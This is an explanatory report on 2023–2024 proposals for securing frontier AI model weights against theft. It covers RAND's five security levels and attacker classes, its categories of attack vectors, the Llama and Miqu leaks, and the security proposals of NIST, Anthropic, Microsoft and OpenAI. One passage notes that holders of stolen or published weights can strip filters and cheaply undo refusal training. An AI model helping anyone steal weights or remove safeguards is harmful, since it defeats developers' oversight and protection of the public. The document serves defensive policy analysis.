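# What policy researchers proposed in 2023–2024 for government's role in securing frontier AI model weights

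## Model weights, theft and the policy setting of 2023–2024

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training and that determine how it responds to any input. Anyone with a copy can run the model. In 2023 and 2024, policy researchers, AI companies and US officials came to regard the theft of weights as a national security problem as well as a commercial one. To prevent it, they proposed, among other things, that government share intelligence about attackers with AI companies, help them vet staff and test defences, write technical standards, and make security a condition of public contracts or a legal requirement.

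The proposals concern frontier models. By the definition of RAND (2024), a non-profit research organisation, a frontier model is one that was at least as capable as the best existing models when its developer built it. This threshold rises as the field advances, so a model may be at the frontier one year and behind it the next, even if its weights have not changed.

### What a thief gains

A language model converts text into numbers and passes them through many layers of arithmetic to produce the next word or piece of a word. The weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that training adjusts, over a vast number of examples, to improve the output. After training, they are stored in a file. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the file was terabytes in size in late 2023. Jason Clinton, the company's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he probably spent almost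 half his working time thinking about how to protect it.

Model weights attract thieves because training a model costs far more than running it. Training requires computing power, data and research, and RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. At that price, GPT-4's reported training budget would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief avoids nearly all of the expense but still needs enough computing power to run the model, and the largest models do not run on consumer hardware.

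A thief who obtains the weights also escapes the developer's control. Most companies at the frontier sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets customers send inputs and receive outputs without obtaining the weights. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Caleb Withers (2024), a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), explained that a provider can filter harmful requests, watch for misuse and cut off an abusive customer, whereas anyone with the weights can usually remove such safeguards easily. Low-cost further training can also undo the training that taught the model to refuse harmful instructions. Withers was writing about weights that developers publish, but his reasoning applies equally to stolen weights because it depends only on who holds the file.

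Besides weights, an AI company's secrets include its source code, training data and model architecture, which is the structure of the network before training. One of RAND's two reasons for concentrating on weights was that their theft poses a greater risk. Weights combine the results of all the costly inputs, so a thief who has them needs little else and may be able to infer the architecture from them. A rival who obtains only the architecture must still find the data and pay for the computing.

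RAND's other reason is that weights are easier to defend than architectures or training data. An architecture contains so little information that an engineer can memorize it and leave with it, and many researchers need to know it. Developers often scrape training data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so they never had exclusive control of it. Weights are bulky enough for a company to notice when someone moves them, and most staff who use them do not need to read the whole file. A company can put the weights behind an interface that answers queries but resists copying. However, it cannot simply lock the model in an isolated room, because customers expect it to be online at all hours.

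Withers's submission gives the best reason to doubt that weights deserve such priority. He argued that knowledge of architecture and training methods can matter for longer than any one set of weights, which becomes less important as better models appear. Leading Chinese laboratories, for instance, had used the published architecture and training process of Meta's Llama models to train comparable models. If he is right, guarding weights protects only a temporary lead, and a company that guards nothing else may lose its next lead through its engineers' conversations. RAND did not deny that the other secrets were important, but left them outside the scope of its study.

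### Theft and open release

Weight theft here means copying a model's weights without the developer's permission, whether the copier is an outsider or an employee. In an open-weight release, the developer chooses to publish the weights. In both cases, people the developer cannot supervise get the weights, and nobody can recall the copies. The difference is consent, and two well-known leaks show that consent can be unclear.

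In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model that approved researchers could download. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent (a file-sharing link) for the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that this was the first time a major technology firm's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. The upload counts as theft under the definition above because Meta had not agreed to publication. However, the uploader did not need to break into Meta's systems, because the company was already sending out copies.

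In a letter of 6 June 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta should have known the model would spread, given how few protections it had attached (Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law, 2023). They asked the company how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through an API or a controlled environment instead. These questions concern who receives a copy of the model, an issue that better server security at Meta would not have resolved.

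The other leak came from a customer. On about 28 January 2024 a user with the handle "Miqu Dev" posted the files of an unfamiliar model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. A few days later Arthur Mensch, head of the French developer Mistral, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old model, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2, Meta's openly published successor to LLaMA. Mensch left a comment suggesting that the poster might consider giving credit, but did not ask for the files to be removed.

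Mistral clearly had not authorised the upload, but it treated the loss as an embarrassment at most. In early tests by users, however, the model equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, on most measures, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. RAND cites both episodes and counts "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model of its time leaked irreversibly.

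The two cases are weak evidence about theft by foreign states. Both involved weights that the developer had given to people outside the company, and nothing suggests that an intelligence service took part in either. They do show that weights can leak through trusted recipients, and that a watermark may help to identify a copy but does not stop anyone from sharing it. The concern about states has other grounds. Senior officials had warned by mid-2023 that China, among others, might try to steal leading companies' models; Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* names Paul Nakasone, head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the State Department's cyberspace ambassador. RAND's researchers looked for attack methods that had succeeded against digital systems in general. This is evidence by analogy, but it is reasonable because weights are stored on the same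 kinds of computers as other valuable files.

### What NTIA concluded about open weights

The debate about publishing weights drew more attention than the debate about stealing them, and the two are easy to confuse. The clearest official statement on publication came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, called for a public consultation and a report on models with widely available weights. NTIA received 332 comments and published its findings on 30 July 2024.

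NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on open weights were currently appropriate or that they never would be. The agency advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance for particular risks, and act if the risks came to substantially outweigh the benefits. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

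This conclusion does not settle what to do about theft, because NTIA reached it by comparing open models with closed ones. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA assessed only "marginal" risks and benefits, and set three conditions for them. The risk had to differ in size between open and closed models, exceed the risk from other technologies and from less capable AI, and come from future open models beyond those already in circulation. This method suits the question of whether a developer should be free to publish weights. Theft of a closed model's weights, however, counts as a risk on the closed side of the comparison. It can make open release look less hazardous by comparison, but a government cannot use it to determine how well a company should guard weights that it has chosen to keep.

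One part of NTIA's advice depends on closed developers keeping their weights secure. The agency wanted officials to track the "policymaking runway", its term for the time between when a capability appears in a leading closed model and when it appears in an open one. During that time, the government can study the closed model and decide whether to act. If a thief copied the closed weights and posted them online, the runway would end immediately.

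One can therefore oppose limits on open release and still want strong protection against theft. Meta took roughly this position in July 2023, when it published Llama 2 and promised to protect the unreleased weights of its frontier models. RAND similarly argued that securing particular copies of a model has no further value once its developer has published it, and that whether to publish should depend on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

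Some critics thought the concern about weights was entirely misplaced. William Falcon, head of the software company Lightning AI, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that it was "too late", because open developers were catching up and people knew how to train models. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, argued that security usually comes from openness because anyone can inspect an open system. Heather Frase of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) said that open weights differ from ordinary open software in who is likely to be harmed. A flaw in ordinary open software is most likely to hurt the person who installed it, she said, whereas the likely victims of open weights are people whom a user deliberately targets.

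Much of this disagreement was about timing. NTIA judged in July 2024 that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than a person could find on the internet. Clinton agreed that the open models of 2023 did not pose the risks that most concerned Anthropic. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told VentureBeat that models might well have significant national security importance within two years, and that companies were not on track to protect them from the attackers who would then want them. The case for government action therefore rested mostly on the need to prepare for future models, and people who doubted that forecast had reason to think action was less urgent.

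### The researchers and their texts

Five organisations outside the AI companies supply most of the policy proposals. RAND wrote the most detailed technical study, though it addressed its recommendations to AI companies and placed government action outside its scope. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank concerned with innovation policy, and some of its most cited proposals on AI security date from 2025, after the period in question. CNAS works on defence and national security, and CSET studies the security implications of new technologies. Gladstone AI is a small company that wrote an action plan on advanced AI for the US State Department. The main dated texts and official acts are these:

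- July 2023: the White House announces voluntary commitments by seven AI companies. Three days later CNAS (2023) publishes its experts' reactions, among them Michael Depp's complaint that the administration's activity on AI safety has been mostly nonbinding.
- September 2023: eight more companies make commitments.
- October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- Late 2023: RAND's interim report on securing weights describes about 40 distinct ways to steal them.
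- Early 2024: Gladstone AI's action plan appears.
- April 2024: CNAS publishes Withers's submission to NTIA.
- Mid-2024: RAND's final report is available, in a version revised in June.
- July 2024: NTIA reports on open weights, with a summary in a fact sheet from NTIA (2024).
- October 2024: President Biden issues a National Security Memorandum on AI.

### The voluntary commitments of July 2023

Official policy on weight theft began on 21 July 2023, when the White House announced commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The third of the eight commitments, published in full in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), deals with weights. The companies agreed to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders, and to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business". They would limit access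 to staff whose jobs required it and run a programme to detect insider threats, with protections consistent with those for their most valuable trade secrets. They would also store and use the weights in "an appropriately secure environment".

The promise applied only to models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, and the text lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of that frontier. Read literally, the promise did not oblige OpenAI to protect the weights of GPT-4. Companies had commercial reasons to protect their weights anyway, and OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared the weights of its most capable models only with Microsoft.

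The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists the companies that joined in September as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Unlike the earlier round, this one measured scope against each company's own models. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers models more powerful than the most advanced one the company itself had produced, so a firm behind the leaders could bring a model within scope without reaching the industry frontier.

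The companies settled very little about open release. According to the White House's fact sheet for the September round, they agreed that weights should be released only when intended and after security risks are considered. The July announcement also included the phrase "only when intended", but Ee and O'Brien pointed out that it didn't explain how a company should decide whether to release weights. Meta could therefore still publish its weights while its competitors withheld theirs.

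The White House described the commitments as a first step and said that new laws, oversight and enforcement would have to follow. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Proposals over the next year and a half addressed what the government's role should be. They can be compared by who sets the security goal, who pays for reaching it, and who checks that a company has reached it.

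The choice of security goal matters because weights can only be called secure against a particular kind of attacker. A company has good reason to protect its own investment, but a theft might also harm people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders. RAND warned that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own organisation. In their voluntary commitments of July 2023, the companies set the goal themselves, based on how they already protected their trade secrets, and did not specify which class of attacker the defences should withstand.

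RAND expected adequate security to require much more investment than companies were on course to make. A company that spends heavily to prevent harm to the public also bears a cost that its less careful competitors avoid. The commitments left companies to pay for security without public money.

A company cannot publish the details of its defences without helping attackers, so outsiders must either take its word or find a trusted inspector. The July text does not provide for an inspector of weight security. The companies did promise "red-teaming" by outside experts, but this means testing what a model can do, including whether it can assist with weapons or cyberattacks. It does not include authorised attempts to break into the company and take the weights. The companies also promised public reports on a model's capabilities, limitations and safety tests, but the text does not require them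 to describe how well they guard the weights.

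## RAND's five security levels and where government help begins

The companies that made voluntary commitments in July 2023 did not specify which attackers their defences should withstand. RAND's final report on securing model weights, published in May 2024, provides a scale for doing so. It sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by their people, time, money and access. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, meant to stop attackers in that class.

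RAND built the scale because general security frameworks increasingly let each organisation define its own needs, so two companies can have very different ideas of what robust security requires. AI companies' own policies on dangerous models committed them to security in proportion to a model's risks, but included no concrete plans for achieving it. RAND offered its levels as a rough blueprint, but stressed that they were neither a standard nor a compliance regime. It also did not say which level any particular model needs.

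### How RAND built the scale

Interviews with experts were a primary source. The report gives their number as 32 in the methodology chapter and 31 in the conclusion, but the groups listed in the methodology add up to 32. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. Six were government specialists in information security for national security, six were prominent figures in the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at frontier AI organisations, and two were specialists in insider threats.

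From these interviews and the published literature, the researchers compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways for an attacker to get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code on the company's machines
- stealing or guessing employees' credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- going around that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy
- exploiting weaknesses specific to AI models and their software
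- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping on equipment
- getting physical access to machines
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, planting or coercing people.

The researchers included attack vectors that had succeeded in the real world, as well as those that most of the experts who commented considered new but likely. They also included a few advanced methods because several experts reported real cases that had never become public, so readers have to rely on the experts' word for these.

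RAND then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and a score of 5 means a chance above 80 per cent. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary defences. An attack counts as successful if it directly helps the attacker get to the weights, even if other steps remain. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2, 4 for OC3 and OC4, and 5 for OC5. Planting a job candidate in the company scores 1 for the first three classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5.

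Experts proposed scores, commented on tentative ones and then debated them at in-person workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND describes the final scores as a "center of mass" of expert opinion rather than averages, and it disregarded opinions that existing evidence directly contradicted. The percentages are therefore expert estimates that were not measured. They shaped the rest of the scale, because a defence against a particular vector generally appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1.

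### The attackers and the levels

RAND defines each class by the largest operation it covers:

| Class | Typical attackers | Resources for one operation | Level meant to stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access | SL3 |
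| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups in standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades | SL5 |

The same state can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets, so a company's safety from a state depends partly on how much that state wants its model. Employees are in the same class as crime syndicates, despite having far fewer resources, because they start with access and because defending against either group takes a similar investment.

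At SL1, a company encrypts its weights, logs who opens them and requires multi-factor authentication. Most of this comes with modern commercial products, and RAND considers it sufficient only against the most trivial attackers.

SL2 mostly means applying the industry's best practices everywhere. Staff log in with physical security keys, an accredited outside firm tries to break in, and the security team sends fake phishing emails to find employees who fall for them. SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at this level.

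SL3 deals with insiders by limiting what trusted people can do. Authorised staff reach the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, and those with access undergo extensive screening every six months. The company also maintains two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely.

Nevo explained the need to limit access in an interview that Rodriguez and Harris (2024) published as *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Suppose a chief executive is 98 per cent sure that each of 50 employees with access to the full weights will not leak them. If the employees' decisions are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98^50, or a little over a third. The 98 per cent is only an illustration, but the example shows how small doubts about individuals add up when many people have access. The experts whom RAND interviewed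 disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified.

At SL4, a company no longer relies on software alone at critical points and builds protections into hardware. One is confidential computing, which keeps weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor. RAND found overwhelming agreement among experts on the value of this technology, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production use. The security team grows to about 100 people, at least ten of whom have dealt directly with attackers as capable as states, and the independent layers of defence increase to four.

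SL5 has eight layers. Armed guards protect the site, nobody works with the system alone, and the weights get the same level of protection as the US government's most closely held classified information. RAND says systems at the lower levels "can likely thwart" their attackers, but says more cautiously that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most OC5 operations.

### Storing the weights, level by level

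Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it and adds stricter ones, as the rules for storing weights show. At SL1 the company keeps the weights mainly in ordinary cloud data centres and trusts employees to keep sensitive files on company systems. At SL2 the company may store the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and it holds the encryption keys in a dedicated key management system. Researchers may still copy the weights to other internal servers if every copy meets the same rules.

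At SL3, the company stores the weights in a few centrally managed places, on machines it shares with no other organisation. No more than 20 people can make copies, and several people, including a key executive, must approve each full copy.

At SL4, the storage is physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. Hardware, such as cables with limited bandwidth, caps how much data can leave. RAND suggests a yearly limit of perhaps 5 per cent of the size of the weights, so a thief would need 20 years to extract the whole file. However, a compressed copy may work nearly as well as the original, and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises designers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. Extracting that much at the 5 per cent rate would take only two years, so the cap would have to be much lower to give the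 same protection. Experts argued heatedly about such limits, which some called incredibly useful and little burden on legitimate users, and others thought ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot meet these storage requirements. It rules out any cloud arrangement that does not give the AI company's hardware at least its own room.

At SL5 the weights can be stored in one of two places, one of which is a network with no outside connection except for uses critical to production. Several people must approve anything that leaves the network, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. At that rate, 60 per cent of a one-terabyte model could leave in a year, so the protection comes more from the people who review each transfer than from the limit.

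The other is a specialised device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without ever releasing it. It would hold the weights, answer queries and allow limited further training, but would have no way to output the weights. RAND expected every model that serves customers to run on these devices, because an isolated network cannot easily serve the public. It knew of no existing version and left open how the devices would work together at scale.

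*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) has since addressed the techniques and know-how behind models, which no company can isolate in the same way.

### What RAND said about government

RAND lists many measures but says little about government. In the chapter on scope, it accepts that governments and the wider research community could do more, but calls such efforts "beyond the scope of this report".

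The report's most quoted statement comes at the end of its description of SL5. RAND wrote that reaching this level was "currently not possible" and that carrying out all its measures "will likely require assistance from the national security community". RAND does not say there which agency should help, what it should do, who should pay, or whether the company could be obliged to accept. The report does not call for a particular government programme, and its conclusion leaves the task of better defining different actors' roles to future work. RAND has since published a separate report on how government and AI developers can strengthen the industry's security.

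In RAND's detailed lists, a company at SL2 and SL3 mostly reports serious breaches to the police and follows guidance that government has already published. Active government help first appears at SL4, in a programme to monitor the reliability of people with direct access to the weights. RAND models it on the US programme for nuclear weapons personnel and suggests support from counterintelligence agencies "if possible".

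RAND refers to government more often at SL5. National security agencies might advise on tamper-proof enclosures and explain the full requirements for protecting top-secret material. The wider national security community might develop trusted software or supply a short list of hardware makers. Executives and people who handle sensitive material would receive counterintelligence support. RAND doesn't require government accreditation even at this level, and several of its references to government are only examples of a sufficiently reliable source.

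The coverage of RAND's 2023 interim report does not suggest that it called for a larger government role. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* describes the report's findings about attack methods and the value of weights, but mentions no proposal from it for government.

### The argument from expertise

RAND's findings still support a case for government involvement, though RAND did not set it out as a single argument. Some states can attack in ways that companies can neither see nor match, and defending against those attacks takes knowledge that government holds. Companies therefore need government's help to withstand the most capable states.

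There is good evidence that states have such capabilities. In the main text, RAND counts eight attack vectors that are probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, though its summary figure shows about a dozen. One of these vectors is access to many zero-days, software flaws that the maker has not yet discovered or fixed.

States can collect these flaws in ways that no company can. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that China requires any researcher or organisation with a presence in the country to report newly found flaws to the government. He said the government then passes them to its own hackers, and the rules set severe penalties for sharing them with almost anyone else. Once a state has built its tools, each further attack also costs little, so the price of developing an attack from scratch is a poor guide to how often states will use it.

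Companies also have trouble judging the threat they face. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, so an estimate based only on detected attacks would understate the danger. But outsiders cannot check testimony about secret operations, and the people who give it may have professional reasons to take the threat seriously. Some attacks did become public, including the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019. Hackers tampered with a software company's updates and opened a hidden way into 18,000 organisations. They exploited more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and the security firm FireEye, and had about 14 months of undetected access, according to Nevo's account in Rodriguez and Harris.

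It is less clear that government has the knowledge companies need. The SolarWinds hackers also breached the Pentagon and the Departments of State and Homeland Security, and RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. An agency may know a lot about attacks and still be unable to stop them, even on its own systems.

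A company can also acquire some of the expertise itself. It can recruit people who have worked against state attackers, and SL4's staffing rules depend on its doing so. It can read the government's published specifications for secure rooms. But it needs the government for access to current intelligence, the power to investigate foreign spies, and classified assessments of suppliers. The case for government help is strongest for these three things, which are more specific than expertise in general.

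SL5 was also out of reach in 2024 partly because nobody had built the necessary equipment. RAND called for more research and development on devices that could hold a model's weights while serving customers. With enough money and time, chip makers and AI companies could do much of that work without secret knowledge. The lack of SL5 security in 2024 therefore does not by itself show that companies needed government knowledge to achieve it.

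The conclusion also assumes that someone should try to stop OC5 attacks. RAND does not make that judgement, since its levels only describe which measures are likely to stop which attacks. A model with modest capabilities might justify only SL2, with no help from intelligence agencies.

### What the experts' disagreement does to the argument

The experts agreed closely on the measures for SL1 and SL2 and differed only over details at SL3. At SL4 and SL5 they disagreed fundamentally about what would work. RAND reports views ranging from the claim that its SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to the claim that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

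If SL3 is enough, the argument that companies need government's expertise largely fails. SL3 is demanding, but a company can reach it with its own staff, commercial services and published guidance. Government might still have reason to pay for security or require it, but it would not have to contribute secret knowledge.

If nothing can stop OC5 operations, SL5 is out of reach even with government help. That help might still be useful against OC4, and it might make the largest operations harder. But a government that accepted this view would have to plan for the theft of any model that a leading state wanted badly enough, and it might prefer to focus on limiting the damage afterwards. RAND acknowledges that planning for a stolen model is important, but its study does not cover it.

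The case for government help with SL5 is therefore convincing only if strong defences make a real difference and companies cannot build them alone. RAND believes both, but its evidence is not conclusive. RAND does not identify which kinds of experts held which views, so readers cannot tell whether those with government experience were more pessimistic than those at companies. The experts disagreed most about physical access, supply chains and human intelligence, where there is little public research and fewer attackers operate. Government may hold some of the evidence that would resolve the disagreement, which gives it a reason to assess the companies' defences and share its conclusions before it commits to anything larger.

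### From a remark to a programme

In 2025 Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, developed the remark about the national security community into a detailed plan. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by IFP, proposed a national effort lasting two to three years. The National Security Council and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy would coordinate it. The plan covers malicious modification and sabotage of AI systems as well as theft, and it assigns tasks in five areas to named agencies.

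For software, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) would share advanced code-auditing methods with AI companies. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would work on rewriting insecure programs and proving mathematically that software behaves as intended. For hardware, the government would pay to move its techniques against tampering and leaked signals into commercial products. The government had previously declined to share some anti-tamper technology because of its sensitivity, Nevo notes, so companies cannot simply buy it. The Commerce Department would map the supply chains behind AI hardware and software, including shipping routes where someone might interfere with equipment.

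CISA and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency would develop screening for people with sensitive access, possibly with changes to employment law. Government hackers from the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers cannot reproduce. Intelligence agencies would collect and share information about threats to AI and speed up security clearances for key people in the industry.

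The most expensive element is a new kind of data centre. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and protect it from the most capable states. He proposed a feasibility study first, then small prototypes that would run finished models but not do their main training, and finally full-scale centres costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

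The government's secret knowledge might justify NSA audits or tests by government hackers, but it does not explain why taxpayers should finance data centres. Nevo's main argument for that funding is that competing companies underinvest in security. He cites Google DeepMind's published plan, which at the time proposed only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By RAND's definition, SL2 does not protect against crime syndicates or insiders.

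Nevo wants the tools ready so that the country can raise security quickly if a model turns out to be strategically important, but he does not propose that every frontier model reach SL5. Agencies could apply the tools to systems they receive from companies, or companies could adopt them directly. He leaves open whether government should require that adoption, reward it or leave it voluntary.

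## What AI developers asked of government

In *Frontier Model Security*, published on 25 July 2023, four days after the White House announced the voluntary commitments, Anthropic argued that frontier models and the research behind them needed far stronger protection than other commercial technologies. It recommended starting with voluntary arrangements, adding security rules for government suppliers soon afterwards, and perhaps introducing regulation in time.

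### Two-party control

Anthropic's main technical recommendation was two-party control, under which nobody can reach a sensitive system alone. Engineers at an AI lab would have no permanent access to the most critical systems. They would instead ask a colleague for temporary access and give a business reason. Anthropic wanted the rule to cover every system used to develop, train, host or deploy a frontier model.

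Nevo's illustration of 50 employees, each with a 2 per cent chance of leaking the weights, shows how much requiring two people to copy them could help. If any employee can copy the file alone, the chance of a leak is about 64 per cent. If copying takes two willing people, the chance that the company employs at least two is 1 − 0.98^50 − 50 × 0.02 × 0.98^49, or about 26 per cent. The real risk could be lower, because the two would have to find each other, or higher, because a careless colleague might approve a dishonest request.

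The same rule slows down outsiders, because a hacker who steals one employee's credentials must also get a second employee to agree. However, two-party control does little against an attacker who bypasses the access system, for example through a flaw in the software that enforces it. Anthropic acknowledged that the control works only on top of ordinary good security. It also wrote that large technology companies already used two-party control widely and that new labs without large resources could adopt it.

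### Software standards and purchasing rules

Anthropic also recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes technical standards, extend its existing Secure Software Development Framework from ordinary programs to model development. Under the proposal, NIST would combine the framework with an industry scheme for recording where each piece of software came from, creating a chain of custody between a model in use and the company that made it. This mainly protects against tampering and helps establish a model's origin, so it is less directly useful against theft than two-party control.

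Anthropic proposed making both practices conditions of federal contracts so that companies would adopt them. It cited a 2021 executive order that led to security rules for government software suppliers, and said the industry had invested heavily to keep its contracts. The proposed conditions would apply to cloud providers as well as AI companies. Because US cloud providers host many frontier developers and also sell to government, Anthropic expected the effect to resemble regulation of the whole market.

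That expectation is only partly convincing. A cloud provider can secure its own buildings, machines and staff, but the customer decides which of its employees may copy its weights. A developer that sold nothing to government could rent well-protected servers and still give half its researchers full access to the weights.

### AI labs as critical infrastructure

Anthropic also wanted government to treat advanced AI as something like "critical infrastructure", the official term for systems such as energy and communications that a country depends on. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), the Secretary of Homeland Security is responsible for identifying this infrastructure in the United States, and the cybersecurity agency CISA has named 16 sectors, including information technology. Anthropic suggested making frontier AI a special sub-sector of information technology.

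Anthropic said the designation would give labs and government agencies a way to cooperate more closely and share information about attacks, as banks and other financial companies already do. It said this would help all labs guard better against attackers with large resources. The request was mostly for information sharing, and the company did not attach any new security duty, public funding or power of inspection to the designation.

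Microsoft also used the term "critical infrastructure", but its concern was AI systems that control power grids, water supplies or traffic. It proposed "safety brakes" that would let people stop those AI systems. An AI lab could be critical infrastructure in Anthropic's sense even if none of its models were used this way.

### Licences and mandatory standards

Microsoft had asked for much more binding rules two months before Anthropic's post. Its blueprint of 25 May 2023 backed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told Congress the week before that government should license the most capable models. Microsoft wanted a new agency to run the system. Developers would need a licence to develop or deploy such a model, and data centre operators would need one to run it.

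To qualify for a licence, a data centre operator would, among other conditions, have to meet technical requirements for cybersecurity and physical security, and exchange threat intelligence on an ongoing basis with the model's developer and a regulator. Microsoft described weights as the "crown jewels" of a model and warned that moving them from one country to another was currently trivial. It did not specify which attackers a licensed data centre should be able to withstand. The licence would still be mandatory in practice, because nobody could lawfully build or run a covered model without one.

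In return, Microsoft offered governments its expertise to help decide which models should need licences, on what conditions, and how to enforce them. It also promised to adopt NIST's framework for managing AI risks, have experts independent of its product teams test high-risk systems, and publish an annual report on its AI governance. The testing and the report cover how AI systems behave, so neither would show outsiders how well Microsoft guards weights.

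On 12 June, OpenAI put its support for licensing in writing in its *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy* (2023). The licences would cover future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licensees could be required to adopt "state-of-the-art security", and licensing companies that supply computing power could help with enforcement. OpenAI left many details open and did not define state-of-the-art security. It did ask that any system for registering large training runs protect the information that companies disclose, since a regulator's files would also be valuable to thieves.

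Anthropic's chief executive was blunter than the company's post when he testified at a Senate hearing the same day, 25 July. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, said that frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" for storing their systems. He described theft as a leak in the AI supply chain, which runs from chipmaking machines to the models on a company's servers. In his view, stealing a trained model was a form of "export", so a country that restricted sales of advanced chips had reason to protect models as well.

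Anthropic's post stresses voluntary practices and purchasing rules, with regulation as a possibility, while Amodei's testimony stresses a mandate. The two are compatible, since Amodei gave no date for his standards and may have had the post's gradual sequence in mind. He said that Anthropic had shared its recommended practices with the government and other labs, and was moving to implement them itself.

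### OpenAI's proposals in 2024

By 2024 OpenAI was describing security measures in detail but asking little of government. In its March 2024 submission to NTIA on open weights, OpenAI (2024) wanted government to bring together experts in offensive hacking, critical infrastructure and AI. They would agree on the most important AI-related cyber threats and build rigorous tests for them, which would measure what a model could help an attacker do. OpenAI made no request about theft. It also praised the voluntary approach of the US AI Safety Institute, a government body set up to study and test advanced models.

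OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, published on 3 May 2024, directly addresses weight theft. OpenAI stressed, as RAND did, that a model, unlike some cryptographic keys, cannot be kept permanently offline, because it has to serve customers. Researchers also need access to weights while they train new models.

OpenAI proposed six measures to add to ordinary security:

- Graphics processors, the chips that do most of the computing for AI, would prove that they were genuine, and weights would stay encrypted until they reached an authorised chip.
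- Sensitive systems would run without an internet connection where possible, and neither other customers nor the cloud provider's own engineers would be able to reach the weights.
- Data centres would have strict physical security, including two-person rules and perhaps remote "kill switches" that isolate a site or wipe its data after a break-in.
- Auditors would check AI infrastructure against standards that cover the particular problems of AI.
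- Defenders would use AI to sort through signs of attack.
- Layers of protection would back each other up, and researchers would keep trying to defeat them.

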